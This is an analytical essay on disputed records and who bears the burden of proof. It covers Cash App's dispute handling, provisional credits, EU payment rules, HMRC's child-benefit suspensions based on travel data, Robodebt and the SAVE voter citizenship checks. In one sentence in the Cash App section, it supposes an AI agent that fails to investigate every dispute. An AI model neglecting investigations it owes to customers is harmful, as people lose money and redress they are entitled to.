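American banks can't increase a customer's share of the loss at any stage because she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on her card, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. An American customer may wait two weeks longer for her money, but she is less likely to have to give it back because of a mistake with her password.

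### How Cash App handled disputes

In January 2025, the CFPB issued an order against Block, which runs the payment app Cash App. The *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Block turned away people who reported unauthorised payments. Block accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. According to *US CFPB fines Cash App-parent Block over insufficient fraud protection*, Block called the issues "historical" and said it strongly disagreed with the regulator.

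Cash App had no live telephone support until February 2021. The number on its payment card led to a recording, so some customers searched online for another number and reached fraudsters, who took over their accounts. Customers who reported a loss in the app received template messages from Block, Cash App's owner. In one, Block asked for details that the law does not require, and if the customer did not reply, it never began or finished the investigation. In another, Block told customers it could do nothing more, although it had not addressed the problem. An AI agent could also fail to investigate every dispute, even if its messages were more polite.

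Block sometimes refused a refund only because the payment came from a "known device" or because the customer had paid the same person before. But fraudsters were persuading Cash App customers to install remote-access software, and a payment made that way could easily seem to come from the customer's own phone. In those cases, Block's log was poor evidence that the customer had authorized the payment.

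It also made customers wait without their money while it investigated. It gave no provisional credits to people who reported that someone had taken over their account or sent an unauthorised payment to another user, although those investigations often took more than 10 business days. For unauthorised payments with Cash App's own card, it failed to give legally required credits in at least 153,866 cases.

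Some customers had funded the disputed payment from an account at another bank. For several years, Block told them to ask that bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. It then challenged at least 75 percent of these requests without assessing whether the customer had authorised the payment. Block nearly always gave in if the other bank tried again, but some banks did not think the extra work was worthwhile.

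The order required Block to pay customers between $75 million and $120 million, plus a $55 million penalty. Cash App's gross profit was about $4 billion in 2023 alone, so a total of at most $175 million may not deter a large company by itself. Other institutions make some of the same mistakes. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found provisional credits that were late, missing or paid without interest.

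### Customers who deny their own payments

A customer may deny a payment she made, for example to keep a pair of shoes without paying for them. She may also be mistaken, because she has forgotten a subscription or does not recognise the seller's name on her statement. If the denial is false and the bank takes the money back from the shop, the shop loses both the shoes and the money.

There are few reliable figures on how often disputes are false, and a company's rate of refused refunds is a poor substitute. Between 2019 and 2022, Block ultimately avoided paying 25 to 36 percent of the chargebacks it received. Block had not investigated most of them, and it usually lost when the other bank persisted, so the rate mainly shows how often the other banks gave up rather than how many chargebacks were false. To find out how many disputes are false, a bank would need a random sample, as a credit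 bureau would to test its filter, and the sample would have to include disputes the bank normally refunds without question.

The case for a provisional credit depends on that rate. Let p be the chance that the customer is telling the truth, h the harm a truthful customer suffers by waiting for the money, and L the average loss when the bank credits someone who is not entitled to the money. The credit does more good than harm if ph is greater than (1−p)L. If the bank recovers 80 percent of the 400-dollar credits it should not have given, L is 80 dollars.

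The Block order gives one possible value for h. It compensates customers for a missing credit at an interest rate of 30 percent a year, up to $50. At that rate, going without $400 from 16 March to 16 April costs a customer about $10, and the credit is worthwhile only if p is above 0.89. But if the missing money makes her late with her rent and she owes $100 in fees, the credit is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.44. A bank usually cannot tell which customers are short of money, and asking them to prove it would take up some of the time the credit is meant to cover.

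A law can discourage people from falsely disputing payments without making everyone wait for a refund. American banks may require customers who report an error by phone to confirm it in writing. If the confirmation does not arrive within 10 business days, the bank need not give a provisional credit, but it may not delay the investigation while it waits. Banks may not charge for an investigation when they find an error, and the CFPB warns that charging when they find none could deter people from reporting real errors.

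### When the customer did send the money

Many victims of fraud make the payment themselves. A caller who claims to be from the bank might tell a customer that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one. The log correctly shows that she sent the money, and she agrees. Her dispute is about who should bear the loss, so better evidence of who made the payment will not settle it.

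American law counts a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the customer initiated it. The law protects her if a fraudster tricks her into revealing her password and then sends the money, and the CFPB criticised Block for refusing refunds in such cases. That protection does not apply if the fraudster persuades her to send the money herself. The directive distinguishes authorised from unauthorised payments in much the same way.

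Payment providers based in Ireland recorded fraud losses of €112.7 million in 2025, and customers bore €84 million of that, about three quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). The total covers payment fraud in general and does not separate scam losses from refunds that banks refused.

A new EU Payment Services Regulation will protect some of these customers and replace much of the directive. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*). Most of the regulation will apply from autumn 2028 at the earliest,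 21 months after it enters into force, and the directive governs disputes until then.

Under Article 59 of the new text, a bank must refund a consumer if a fraudster deceived her by posing as that bank through a channel that seemed to belong to it, such as its phone number. She has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund her or explain its refusal, and it may refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect her of fraud or gross negligence. Before deciding that she was grossly negligent, it must ask for her account. It must not count her silence against her or expect information she could not reasonably have. This would help people who are telling the truth but have no documents.

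The new right does not cover a payment to someone who posed as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. This limit has some logic, because a bank can do more about the misuse of its own name than about a stranger's WhatsApp messages. Refunding every scam would also invite false claims, since two friends could arrange a payment and then report it as fraud. But a victim who believed a fake police officer may have been no more careless than one who believed a fake bank clerk, and she would still bear the whole loss.

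Stopping such a payment costs less than disputing it later. When a customer raises her spending limit by phone or in an app, the regulation delays the change by four hours unless she has chosen a different delay in advance, so a fraudster would have to keep her convinced for that long. The regulation also requires banks to monitor payments more closely, and they may have to refund the customer if they don't, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

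### Why a refund is easier to reverse than a missed rent payment

A bank can refund a customer before it is sure of the facts because, if it wrongly credits her with 400 dollars, it has a claim for that amount against someone whose account it runs. If it wrongly withholds the money, she may miss her rent, and a refund in April will not undo an eviction notice she received in March. The CFPB listed customers' inability to pay bills among the harms that Block's poor support had caused or was likely to cause.

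This argument is weaker for larger sums. A dishonest customer has more reason to withdraw and disappear with 40,000 dollars than with 400, and the bank would lose more if she did. Reversing the credit can also cause the harm that the credit was meant to prevent. A customer who forgot about a payment may have spent the credit by the time the bank takes it back, and then miss her rent in May instead of March. Five business days of protected payments would not help her if the rent is due on the sixth business day, but repaying in instalments might.

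The argument fails if the refund would go to the thief. Someone who has taken over an account may be able to withdraw the refund the same day, so the bank has to lock the account first. But a lock also keeps the real customer from her money. Block regularly took weeks to unfreeze accounts even after customers had won their appeals. Under the order, Block must explain a freeze within 24 hours, unless law enforcement forbids it, and decide an appeal within 10 business days. Even 10 business days may be too long for a customer with rent to pay. Once she has proved who she is, the bank could open a new account for her and pay the provisional credit into it.

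## British child benefit stopped because of travel records

In 2025 HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped paying child benefit to parents it suspected of having emigrated, and then asked them to prove that they still lived in the United Kingdom. Banks, by contrast, must often return a customer's money while they investigate her dispute. HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants this way between August and October, and about 14,400 of them turned out to be entitled to the money, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive (Marks, 2026).

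HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents generally qualify if they live in the UK and are responsible for a child under 16, or for a teenager still in school or training. HMRC may have no contact with a family between the claim for a newborn and the child's 16th birthday, so it depends on parents to report that they have moved abroad. If they don't, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2 percent of child benefit payments, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

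### From a missing return to a stopped payment

To find parents who had left, HMRC used records held by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders. The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. It sent a match to HMRC if the claimant seemed to have flown out and stayed away for at least 12 weeks.

HMRC then removed some people from the matches, such as those who had died or who worked abroad for the government. For the rest, staff suspended the payment and wrote to the claimant, giving them a month to prove residence. They asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family's doctor. If the claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

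Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) also had to answer 73 questions on a 14-page form. Some people who move there keep their right to child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them. But it sent the form to every claimant who had flown to those countries, and it believes they were the majority.

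The Home Office had warned HMRC that travel data could not establish where someone lived and should only be a starting point for enquiries. A record of a flight to Italy shows at most that a person went to Italy. HMRC could conclude that she had emigrated only by assuming that the data would also record any return.

### How residents came to look like emigrants

Some claimants had never left the country. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who cancel or miss the flight, and the government collects no border-control data on departures that could correct this. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* describes a woman who lost her benefit for failing to return from Norway. She had never gone, because the wedding she planned to attend there was called off. Another woman had missed her flight because she was in intensive care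 with sepsis. HMRC asked such people for tickets from return journeys they had never made.

Others had come home by a route missing from the data. The first rollout used only flight records, so a family that flew to France and took the ferry back could seem to have stayed there. The worst gap was in Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew from Belfast to Italy for a short break and returned through Dublin. A bus from Dublin airport reaches Belfast in under two hours, and there are no British passport checks at the land border. HMRC wrote that she had left on 19 May 2025 and it had "no record of your return".

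According to Marks's figures, 744 of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry were eligible. That is 90 percent, compared with about 60 percent in the rest of the country. HMRC could have predicted a difference, because the Home Office had documented gaps in its data on routes through Ireland.

A missing record of a return flight also makes a short trip look like emigration. Simon Pilbrow, who works at Tesco in England, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow. Two years later, HMRC told him it had no record of his return. Parents can usually keep the benefit during an absence of less than eight weeks, so his holiday should not have affected it. But without a record of the return flight, the data could not show how long he had been away.

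In a few cases the travel record may have belonged to someone else. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, lost her benefit because she had supposedly moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been there.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The matches included 2,245 people whom HMRC eventually found ineligible and 1,938 whom it cleared. The matching wrongly picked out only about 1 percent of the sample, but it correctly picked out only about 1 percent too, so nearly half of the matches were false. A clerk or an AI agent handling a disputed match needs to know what share of matches are false, because the claimant has already been matched.

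### The check that HMRC moved

In the pilot, experienced staff looked up each match in the Pay As You Earn system, through which employers report wages. If the claimant seemed to have a continuing job in Britain, HMRC did not open an enquiry and the payments continued. This check required nothing from the claimant, and it was independent because a mistake in an airline's data would not affect what an employer reported.

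HMRC had planned to use staff who had done similar work on tax credits for the rollout. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for them. In May 2025, a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff decided to move the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed how the change would affect eligible families.

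HMRC later ran a simpler payroll check on the people whose payments it had already suspended. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
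| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible people whose payments stopped | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The pilot did not reveal the full problem, partly because it tested a different procedure. It included the payroll check and used only the previous 12 months of travel, whereas the rollout went back five years. Nobody at HMRC had planned the longer period or noticed it until the rollout had begun. It created more opportunities for a return journey to be missing from the records, and it brought in parents whose child was born after the supposed absence. Northern Irish families made up only about 3 percent of the first rollout. If their share of the pilot was similar, it would have included little more than 100 of them, and HMRC could easily have overlooked their results.

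But the pilot had already shown that many suspensions were mistaken. HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 people in it, and 39 percent of them were eligible. HMRC regarded this result as a success because only half of its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error. It also underestimated the mistakes at first, since an early government answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, put the number of eligible people at 933 instead of 1,411. By the time of the audit, HMRC had reclassified nearly 500 families as eligible, presumably because they challenged the decision.

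Restoring the payroll check would have spared 5,327 people in the rollout, but another 8,829 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments. Some would have been self-employed or out of work, with no employer to report their wages.

HMRC suggests that the share of ineligible people fell after the pilot because claimants could then confirm their residence by phone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably made the check easier to pass. Some of the people HMRC cleared may therefore have been living abroad. But HMRC also treats people who do not reply as ineligible, and some of them may live in Britain. Pearson ignored her letter because she thought it was a scam, and contacted HMRC only when her payment did not arrive. HMRC reinstated her benefit a week later.

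### Why the published figures disagree

Newspapers reported in December 2025 that, according to HMRC, only 4.3 percent of the 23,794 suspended claimants had been claiming wrongly. Seven months later, HMRC put the figure for the same people at 39 percent.

| Position at | Eligible, as first published | Ineligible, as first published | Still open | Eligible, as HMRC later revised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
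| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 | – | – | 2,500 |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 | 10,800 |
| End of December 2025 | about 17,000 | 1,109 | about 5,600 | 12,800 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | about 500 | 13,700 |
| April 2026, from the audit | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | 14,100 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | about 100 | 14,400 |

The figures for 30 November come from *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2025). Dividing 1,019 by 23,794 gives 4.3 percent, but a third of the cases were still open. Most people who lived in Britain could prove it fairly quickly, and HMRC cleared thousands of them automatically from payroll data. People who had left had less reason to reply, so most findings against claimants came in January and February. An institution that uses past disputes to estimate how often its records are wrong should therefore wait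 until nearly all the disputes have closed, or it will mostly count the easy cases.

HMRC also made mistakes in its own records. The records included people whom HMRC had assessed but never opened an enquiry into, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs. This is why the number of eligible people seems to fall between December and February. In January HMRC said it had reinstated 71 percent of the claims, as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported, but it later revised this to about 60 percent. It also corrected the number of Northern Irish claimants from 346 to about 800.

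The remaining differences come from how each body counts. The auditors treated 507 claims as undecided because the claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider, while HMRC kept counting such people as ineligible unless they won. Some did, so its total of ineligible people fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July. The National Audit Office's press release for the audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, mentions "over 8000" eligible people who lost payments without warning. That number leaves out the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared, although HMRC had stopped their payments too.

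### Was it worth stopping the payments first?

HMRC has a reasonable case for using travel data. Its older methods did not reliably find people who left the country without telling it, whereas the enquiries it opened over three months in 2025 eventually identified more than 9,000 ineligible claimants. HMRC also considered asking all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, but the travel data let it contact fewer than 2 percent of them. The auditors also want HMRC to keep trying new methods of this kind.

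The savings have been smaller than HMRC expected. It had hoped to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, about £14 for every pound it spent. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, a shortfall partly due to its decision to stop opening enquiries at the end of October. Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short of the roughly £350 million in the government's 2024 budget.

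This doesn't show that HMRC had to stop the payments before asking claimants. An average family receives about £40 a week, or £170 a month. If HMRC had kept paying everyone for one more month while it waited for replies, the 9,300 ineligible claimants would have received about £1.6 million more, less than 3 percent of the £60 million. HMRC could have tried to recover that money. By suspending everyone, it withheld about £2.5 million a month from the 14,400 people entitled to it, although it later paid them what it owed.

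Another argument for suspension was that it had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us", according to an internal HMRC document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Pearson's case suggests that it did. But HMRC could get the same effect by suspending payments only for people who had not answered a first letter, an approach it has since adopted.

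HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a small administrative burden. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it handled more than 22,500 calls from people in the first rollout. Around mid-October, when calls increased, its staff realised that something was wrong. Complaints about child benefit did not rise, so an institution that monitored only complaints would have missed the problem.

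By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it regards this as a sign that the harm was limited. But it paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, and many parents may not have thought a claim worth the effort after sending in bank statements and medical records. HMRC did not record how long eligible families waited for their money, so it cannot give an average.

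### Asking first

HMRC began to change the procedure in late October 2025. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, set up a team to take their calls and let them confirm their residence by phone. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments through the payroll check.

A second rollout began in March 2026. HMRC now checks payroll data before it contacts anyone, and the Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its matching. HMRC also leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and parents whose child was born after the absence. Everyone else gets a letter and has a month to reply while the payments continue. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the benefit and allows another month before it decides. The first form has 15 questions instead of 73, and claimants no longer need letters from a school or doctor.

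The new form also allows for people who did not travel as planned, a change an advice organisation had asked for. They sign a declaration and then send evidence that they live in Britain. Another organisation worried that a month was too short, because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. It found almost half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible, compared with 39 percent in the first rollout. Excluding the 5,327 people cleared by payroll data, the rate in the first rollout was already 49 percent, so the other new filters have not yet made a visible difference. They may do so later, since the first cases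 to close in 2025 were mostly those of eligible people.

The greater improvement is for the eligible half. They still have to find tickets and bank statements, but if they reply in time, they lose no money while HMRC reads the documents.

To make up for the lower savings, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel again. It promises not to open enquiries about absences that ended before the claim began, or to investigate anyone twice for the same absence. Even so, a longer period will cover more old holidays, and few people keep a boarding pass for years. HMRC is also testing other sources, including border data on arrivals and the tax returns of self-employed people. Arrival data could have shown that Pilbrow landed at Heathrow, and tax returns might clear some people whom the payroll check cannot.

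### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had already drawn wrong conclusions from another agency's data. Under the Robodebt scheme, it spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and made them disprove the resulting debts. Before the scheme, its staff had often asked employers for payslips when the figures conflicted. The government saved money by leaving this work to recipients, much as HMRC saved skilled staff time by moving the payroll check.

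In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay the debt. A yearly total could not show what she had earned in any fortnight, so the government had no proof that she owed anything. In 2021 a judge of the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.73 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, and had collected about 751 million of it.

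The Royal Commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law, but that the proposal Cabinet approved in 2015 did not mention this advice. The government refunded what it had collected and also agreed to pay compensation in two settlements, of which the court approved 112 million dollars in 2021 and another 475 million in 2026.

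HMRC corrected its procedure within weeks, while Robodebt continued for more than four years. The errors also differed. In Robodebt, the yearly incomes were generally true, and only the conclusion about each fortnight was false. In the British cases, some travel records were false, while others were true but led HMRC to a false conclusion. The airline could have settled the case of the woman with the cancelled wedding by confirming that she never flew to Norway. It would also have confirmed that the mother from Belfast flew to Italy, but HMRC would still have been wrong about where she lived. To find that out, HMRC needed evidence from after the trip, such as wages from a job in Belfast or her child's attendance at school.

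## American voters flagged as non-citizens

In 2025 American states began to check their entire voter rolls against federal citizenship records, and some then removed citizens whom those records still listed as foreigners. Unlike the flight records from which HMRC tried to infer where a family lived, these records directly cover what officials want to know, but they are often years out of date.

The states use Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a tool run by U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The government created it in 1987 to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Election offices could use it too but rarely did, because they had to pay for each search, enter one name at a time and supply an immigration number that they seldom had (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE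 System Performs in Practice*).

In March 2025, President Trump ordered a change to the USCIS system that states use to check voters' citizenship. By late May, states could upload long lists of names for free, with Social Security numbers instead of immigration numbers. A USCIS official said his team had tested and released the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. By May 2026, states had run at least 67 million registrations through the system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility*.

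### Why citizens show up as foreigners

Suppose a woman moved to Texas on a work visa in 2010, got a Social Security number and became a citizen in 2019. Texas uploads her name, date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number to SAVE, which first checks the Social Security Administration's files. In those files, the code A means a citizen and B means a foreigner who may work. Her code is still B. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), she did not have to report her new citizenship until she needed a replacement card or claimed a benefit.

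If SAVE can find her immigration number, it searches 16 other federal systems. The government's lawyer, Sauer (2026), writes in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that if those don't confirm she is a citizen, an analyst looks further, in paper files if necessary. If SAVE can't find the number, the automatic search stops, and Texas has to supply the number or ask her for proof. The department holds some of the most accurate citizenship records, but a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search them without the number.

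*Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements Program System of Records Notice* (Blair and van Dijk, 2025) explains that new citizens can avoid this problem by letting USCIS notify Social Security of their citizenship or by reporting it themselves. But someone who became a citizen years ago had no reason to think that an old Social Security code would affect her right to vote.

Other flagged voters became citizens through their parents and never went through a naturalisation ceremony. Anthony Nel came to Texas from South Africa at eight and became a citizen at 16, when his parents did. SAVE flagged him in 2025, when he was in his late twenties and had voted regularly since he was 18. According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS told Congress that such cases are among its most common errors, because government databases can still list these children as green-card holders.

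People often gain American citizenship but rarely lose it, so an old record that someone was a citizen is still good evidence, while an old record that they were not becomes less reliable every year. SAVE can therefore clear most voters, but its flags need checking. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that a December 2026 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, similarly found that SAVE performs poorly as the only check on citizenship but is useful as a first screen.

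### A tiny error rate and a large one

USCIS said the first 60 million checks identified about 24,000 potential non-citizens, or 400 in every million. Texas checked its whole roll of more than 18 million voters and got 2,724 names, about 150 in every million. County officials who reviewed the flagged names found citizens among them.

| County | Flagged | Later identified as citizens |
|---|---|---|
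| Denton, Texas | 84 | at least 12 (14%) |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | at least 11 (11%) |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 (55%) |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 (81%) |

The Missouri figures cover the names that dropped off the lists in January 2026, after USCIS improved its search, partly by adding passport records. Missouri had also searched only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to suspect, so its results can't be compared directly with Texas's.

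Travis County has given different figures for how many of its 97 flagged voters had proved their citizenship. In December 2025 it learned that 11 had shown proof to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. But in a filing with Homeland Security, the county said that the department had verified 65, according to The Washington Times. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) reports that officials said in September 2026 that at least 10 percent and probably up to 21 percent were citizens. The lower figures are safer to use because the 65 may include every flagged voter who registered through the department, whether or not it had kept their documents.

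Denton County's 14 percent is also a minimum. Of its 84 flagged voters, 12 proved they were citizens, and another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, but election workers had registered them anyway. The county could not clearly determine whether the other 58 were citizens. Depending on how many of them were, SAVE was wrong about 14 to 83 percent of the people it flagged. The county's elections administrator suspected that most of the flagged voters were citizens.

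The Bipartisan Policy Center's study gives the best overall estimate, though it has detailed data from only four jurisdictions. Stella reports in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* that SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked, and that 22 percent of those flagged turned out to be citizens. The researchers think the true share is probably higher.

At those rates, SAVE would flag about 180 people in a roll of a million voters, and about 40 of them would be citizens. Those 40 would be only 0.004 percent of the voters but more than a fifth of the people flagged, because non-citizens are so rare on voter rolls. When someone disputes a flag, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are wrong, as with HMRC's travel matches.

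The department's accuracy figure is easy to misread for a similar reason. USCIS told Congress that its staff got 98 percent of manual checks right in 2025, down from 99 percent in 2024, and it lowered its target from 99 to 97 percent. It said cases had become more complex and many experienced employees had left.

Suppose that analysts check 1,000 people who say they are citizens, and 920 of them are. The analysts correctly flag all 80 non-citizens but also flag 20 citizens. They are right in 98 percent of cases, yet 20 of the 100 people they flag are citizens. The official accuracy figure could therefore be true even if about one in five flagged voters were citizens.

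### What SAVE found and why states want it

SAVE has also found people who should not have been on the rolls. *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?* (Putterman, 2026) reports that Polk County, Florida, which has about 444,900 registered voters, confirmed that 69 flagged people were non-citizens and removed them. The county could not say how many people SAVE had flagged, so the tool's error rate there is unknown. Alachua County removed nine, three of whom had voted in the previous four years. In April 2026, Utah used SAVE to help audit more than two million voter records and found 27 non-citizens and 25 likely non-citizens.

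The U.S. Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* (2026) has the largest count. It linked more than 24,000 voter records from that election to non-citizens and 128 million to citizens, or about 190 non-citizens per million voters analysed. Another 32 million records are still to be analysed. The bureau describes its matches as high-confidence, but it relies partly on Social Security and USCIS records, so some of the 24,000 may be citizens whose entries are outdated.

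States have good reasons to want such a tool. Federal law requires them to keep accurate rolls, but most only ask people to swear they are citizens when they register. Their own attempts to find non-citizens had gone badly. In 2019, Texas wrongly flagged at least 25,000 citizens and had to give up, according to Blair and van Dijk. A list of 2,724 people would be a great improvement on that even if half of them were citizens. Stephen Richer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects SAVE to have little effect on how elections run but thinks it may slightly improve the rolls (Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program*).

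In an April 2026 letter to USCIS, Texas Secretary of State Jane Nelson called SAVE "a critically important data set" and asked the agency to tell her if it could confirm that any of the people it had flagged were citizens. By July she had received no reply, The Texas Tribune reported.

### Who has to prove what

Homeland Security argues that SAVE only reports that it could not confirm someone's citizenship, without declaring them a non-citizen, and that the state decides what to do. Texas sent its list to the counties without checking it, because the secretary of state's office did not consider itself an investigative agency. The counties received little guidance, and some wrote to every flagged voter to ask for proof of citizenship. Each office had passed the question to another that was no better able to answer it, and voters were left to prove their own citizenship.

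States differ in what they do while the question is open:

| State | What officials do with a flagged registration | Can the person vote in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ask for proof within 30 days, then cancel | Yes, until cancellation |
| Florida | Allow 30 days to respond with proof or ask for a hearing, then remove | Yes, until removal |
| North Carolina | Hold a hearing before any cancellation | Yes, until the decision |
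| Kansas | Mark it as pending until they resolve the case | Yes, but the ballot may not count |
| Missouri | Suspended it in 2025, before confirming the result | No |
| Ohio | Cancel promptly and restore on proof | No |

Texas voters can also restore a cancelled registration by showing proof of citizenship at an elections office or at the polls. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, argues that the state's rule endangers nobody's rights because such proof restores a registration immediately. This is true for someone who has a valid passport and knows about the cancellation. Nel's notice came in an envelope that looked to him like junk mail. His passport had expired, the new one took more than 30 days to arrive, and his county cancelled his registration. Blair and van Dijk cite research finding that about 9 percent of voting-age citizens cannot easily get proof of their citizenship. The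 share may be lower among naturalised citizens, since they received a certificate.

Texas and Florida treat silence as a failure to prove citizenship, but Utah's experience suggests that silence is poor evidence of non-citizenship. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* describes an earlier review in which Utah compared its roll with driving-licence data and found 71,314 voters whose citizenship was unclear. Using SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and staff reduced it to 486 by checking the state's own information. Utah then wrote to all 486 and got only 52 replies. By the end of the review, it had confirmed one non-citizen.

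If Utah had removed everyone who did not reply, 434 people would have lost their registrations. Its later audit found 52 confirmed or likely non-citizens. Even if all 52 had been among the 434, nearly nine in ten of those removed would have been people whom neither review identified as non-citizens.

Utah's method also spared most citizens from having to answer a letter. Texas could have done something similar, because its licensing department keeps copies of passports and other proof of citizenship from people who register to vote through it. When Potter County asked the department about its nine flagged voters, it quickly learned that three had proof on file. This is an independent check, much like the payroll check that HMRC postponed until after it had stopped child benefit. Texas did not ask the department to check the whole list before sending it to the counties. It has since requested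 that check, but voting-rights groups had already sued over the omission in March 2026, and the case was still pending in July.

Licence records can also be out of date, and Nelson wrote that some show the wrong current citizenship status. A copy of an American passport in the file should end the enquiry. An old "non-citizen" entry is not enough to end it, because the entry may date from the same years as the Social Security code.

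Telling officials to check again may not be enough. Before the expansion, agencies that used SAVE were supposed to request additional verification when the first search was inconclusive. According to Blair and van Dijk, a 2017 government audit found that most of the agencies told to do this between 2012 and 2016 had not completed the extra steps. Software that kept a name off the removal list until someone recorded a second check would be harder to ignore.

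### What to do before election day

A cancelled registration does little harm in February if the voter can restore it by November, but a cancellation in October may keep her from voting, which no later correction can undo. A non-citizen's registration does no harm to an election until they vote, so outside election season the state loses little by giving people more than 30 days to respond. Missouri plans to allow 90 days when it writes to the voters still on its list, although it had told counties to suspend them before it verified the results. In St. Louis, the election board followed its lawyer's advice and left flagged voters' eligibility unchanged.

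Close to an election, Kansas's approach is a reasonable interim measure. Officials set the voter's ballot aside so they can count it if she proves to be a citizen and reject it if she doesn't. But this protects her only if they settle the case before they finish the count. If they reject the ballot because the case is unresolved, she loses her vote just as she would if they had cancelled her registration.

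A mistaken flag can also lead to a criminal investigation, since falsely claiming citizenship when registering is a crime. The Washington Times reported that by March 2026, Homeland Security had referred more than 20,000 names to its investigators. If a county clears a voter but nobody tells the investigators, she may still be under suspicion. Whoever corrects the voter roll also needs to notify every office that received the flag.

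### The courts and the November elections

On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded version of SAVE. She held that the government had broken the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act by sharing people's records in this way and failing to consult the public first. She called the citizenship data unreliable but did not rule on the separate claim that the records were too inaccurate to meet the Privacy Act's standard.

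In July, a federal court in Florida ordered the government to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under an earlier settlement. An appeals court left Sooknanan's ruling in force on 4 September, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September while the appeal continues. The Court's three liberal justices dissented.

That order came 39 days before the midterm elections. Federal law bars most states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before an election, so PBS News expected little immediate effect. Counties could still investigate people SAVE had flagged earlier, as they could under the June ruling. According to Stella, the Trump administration tried to get states to throw out thousands of ballots before the elections but largely failed.

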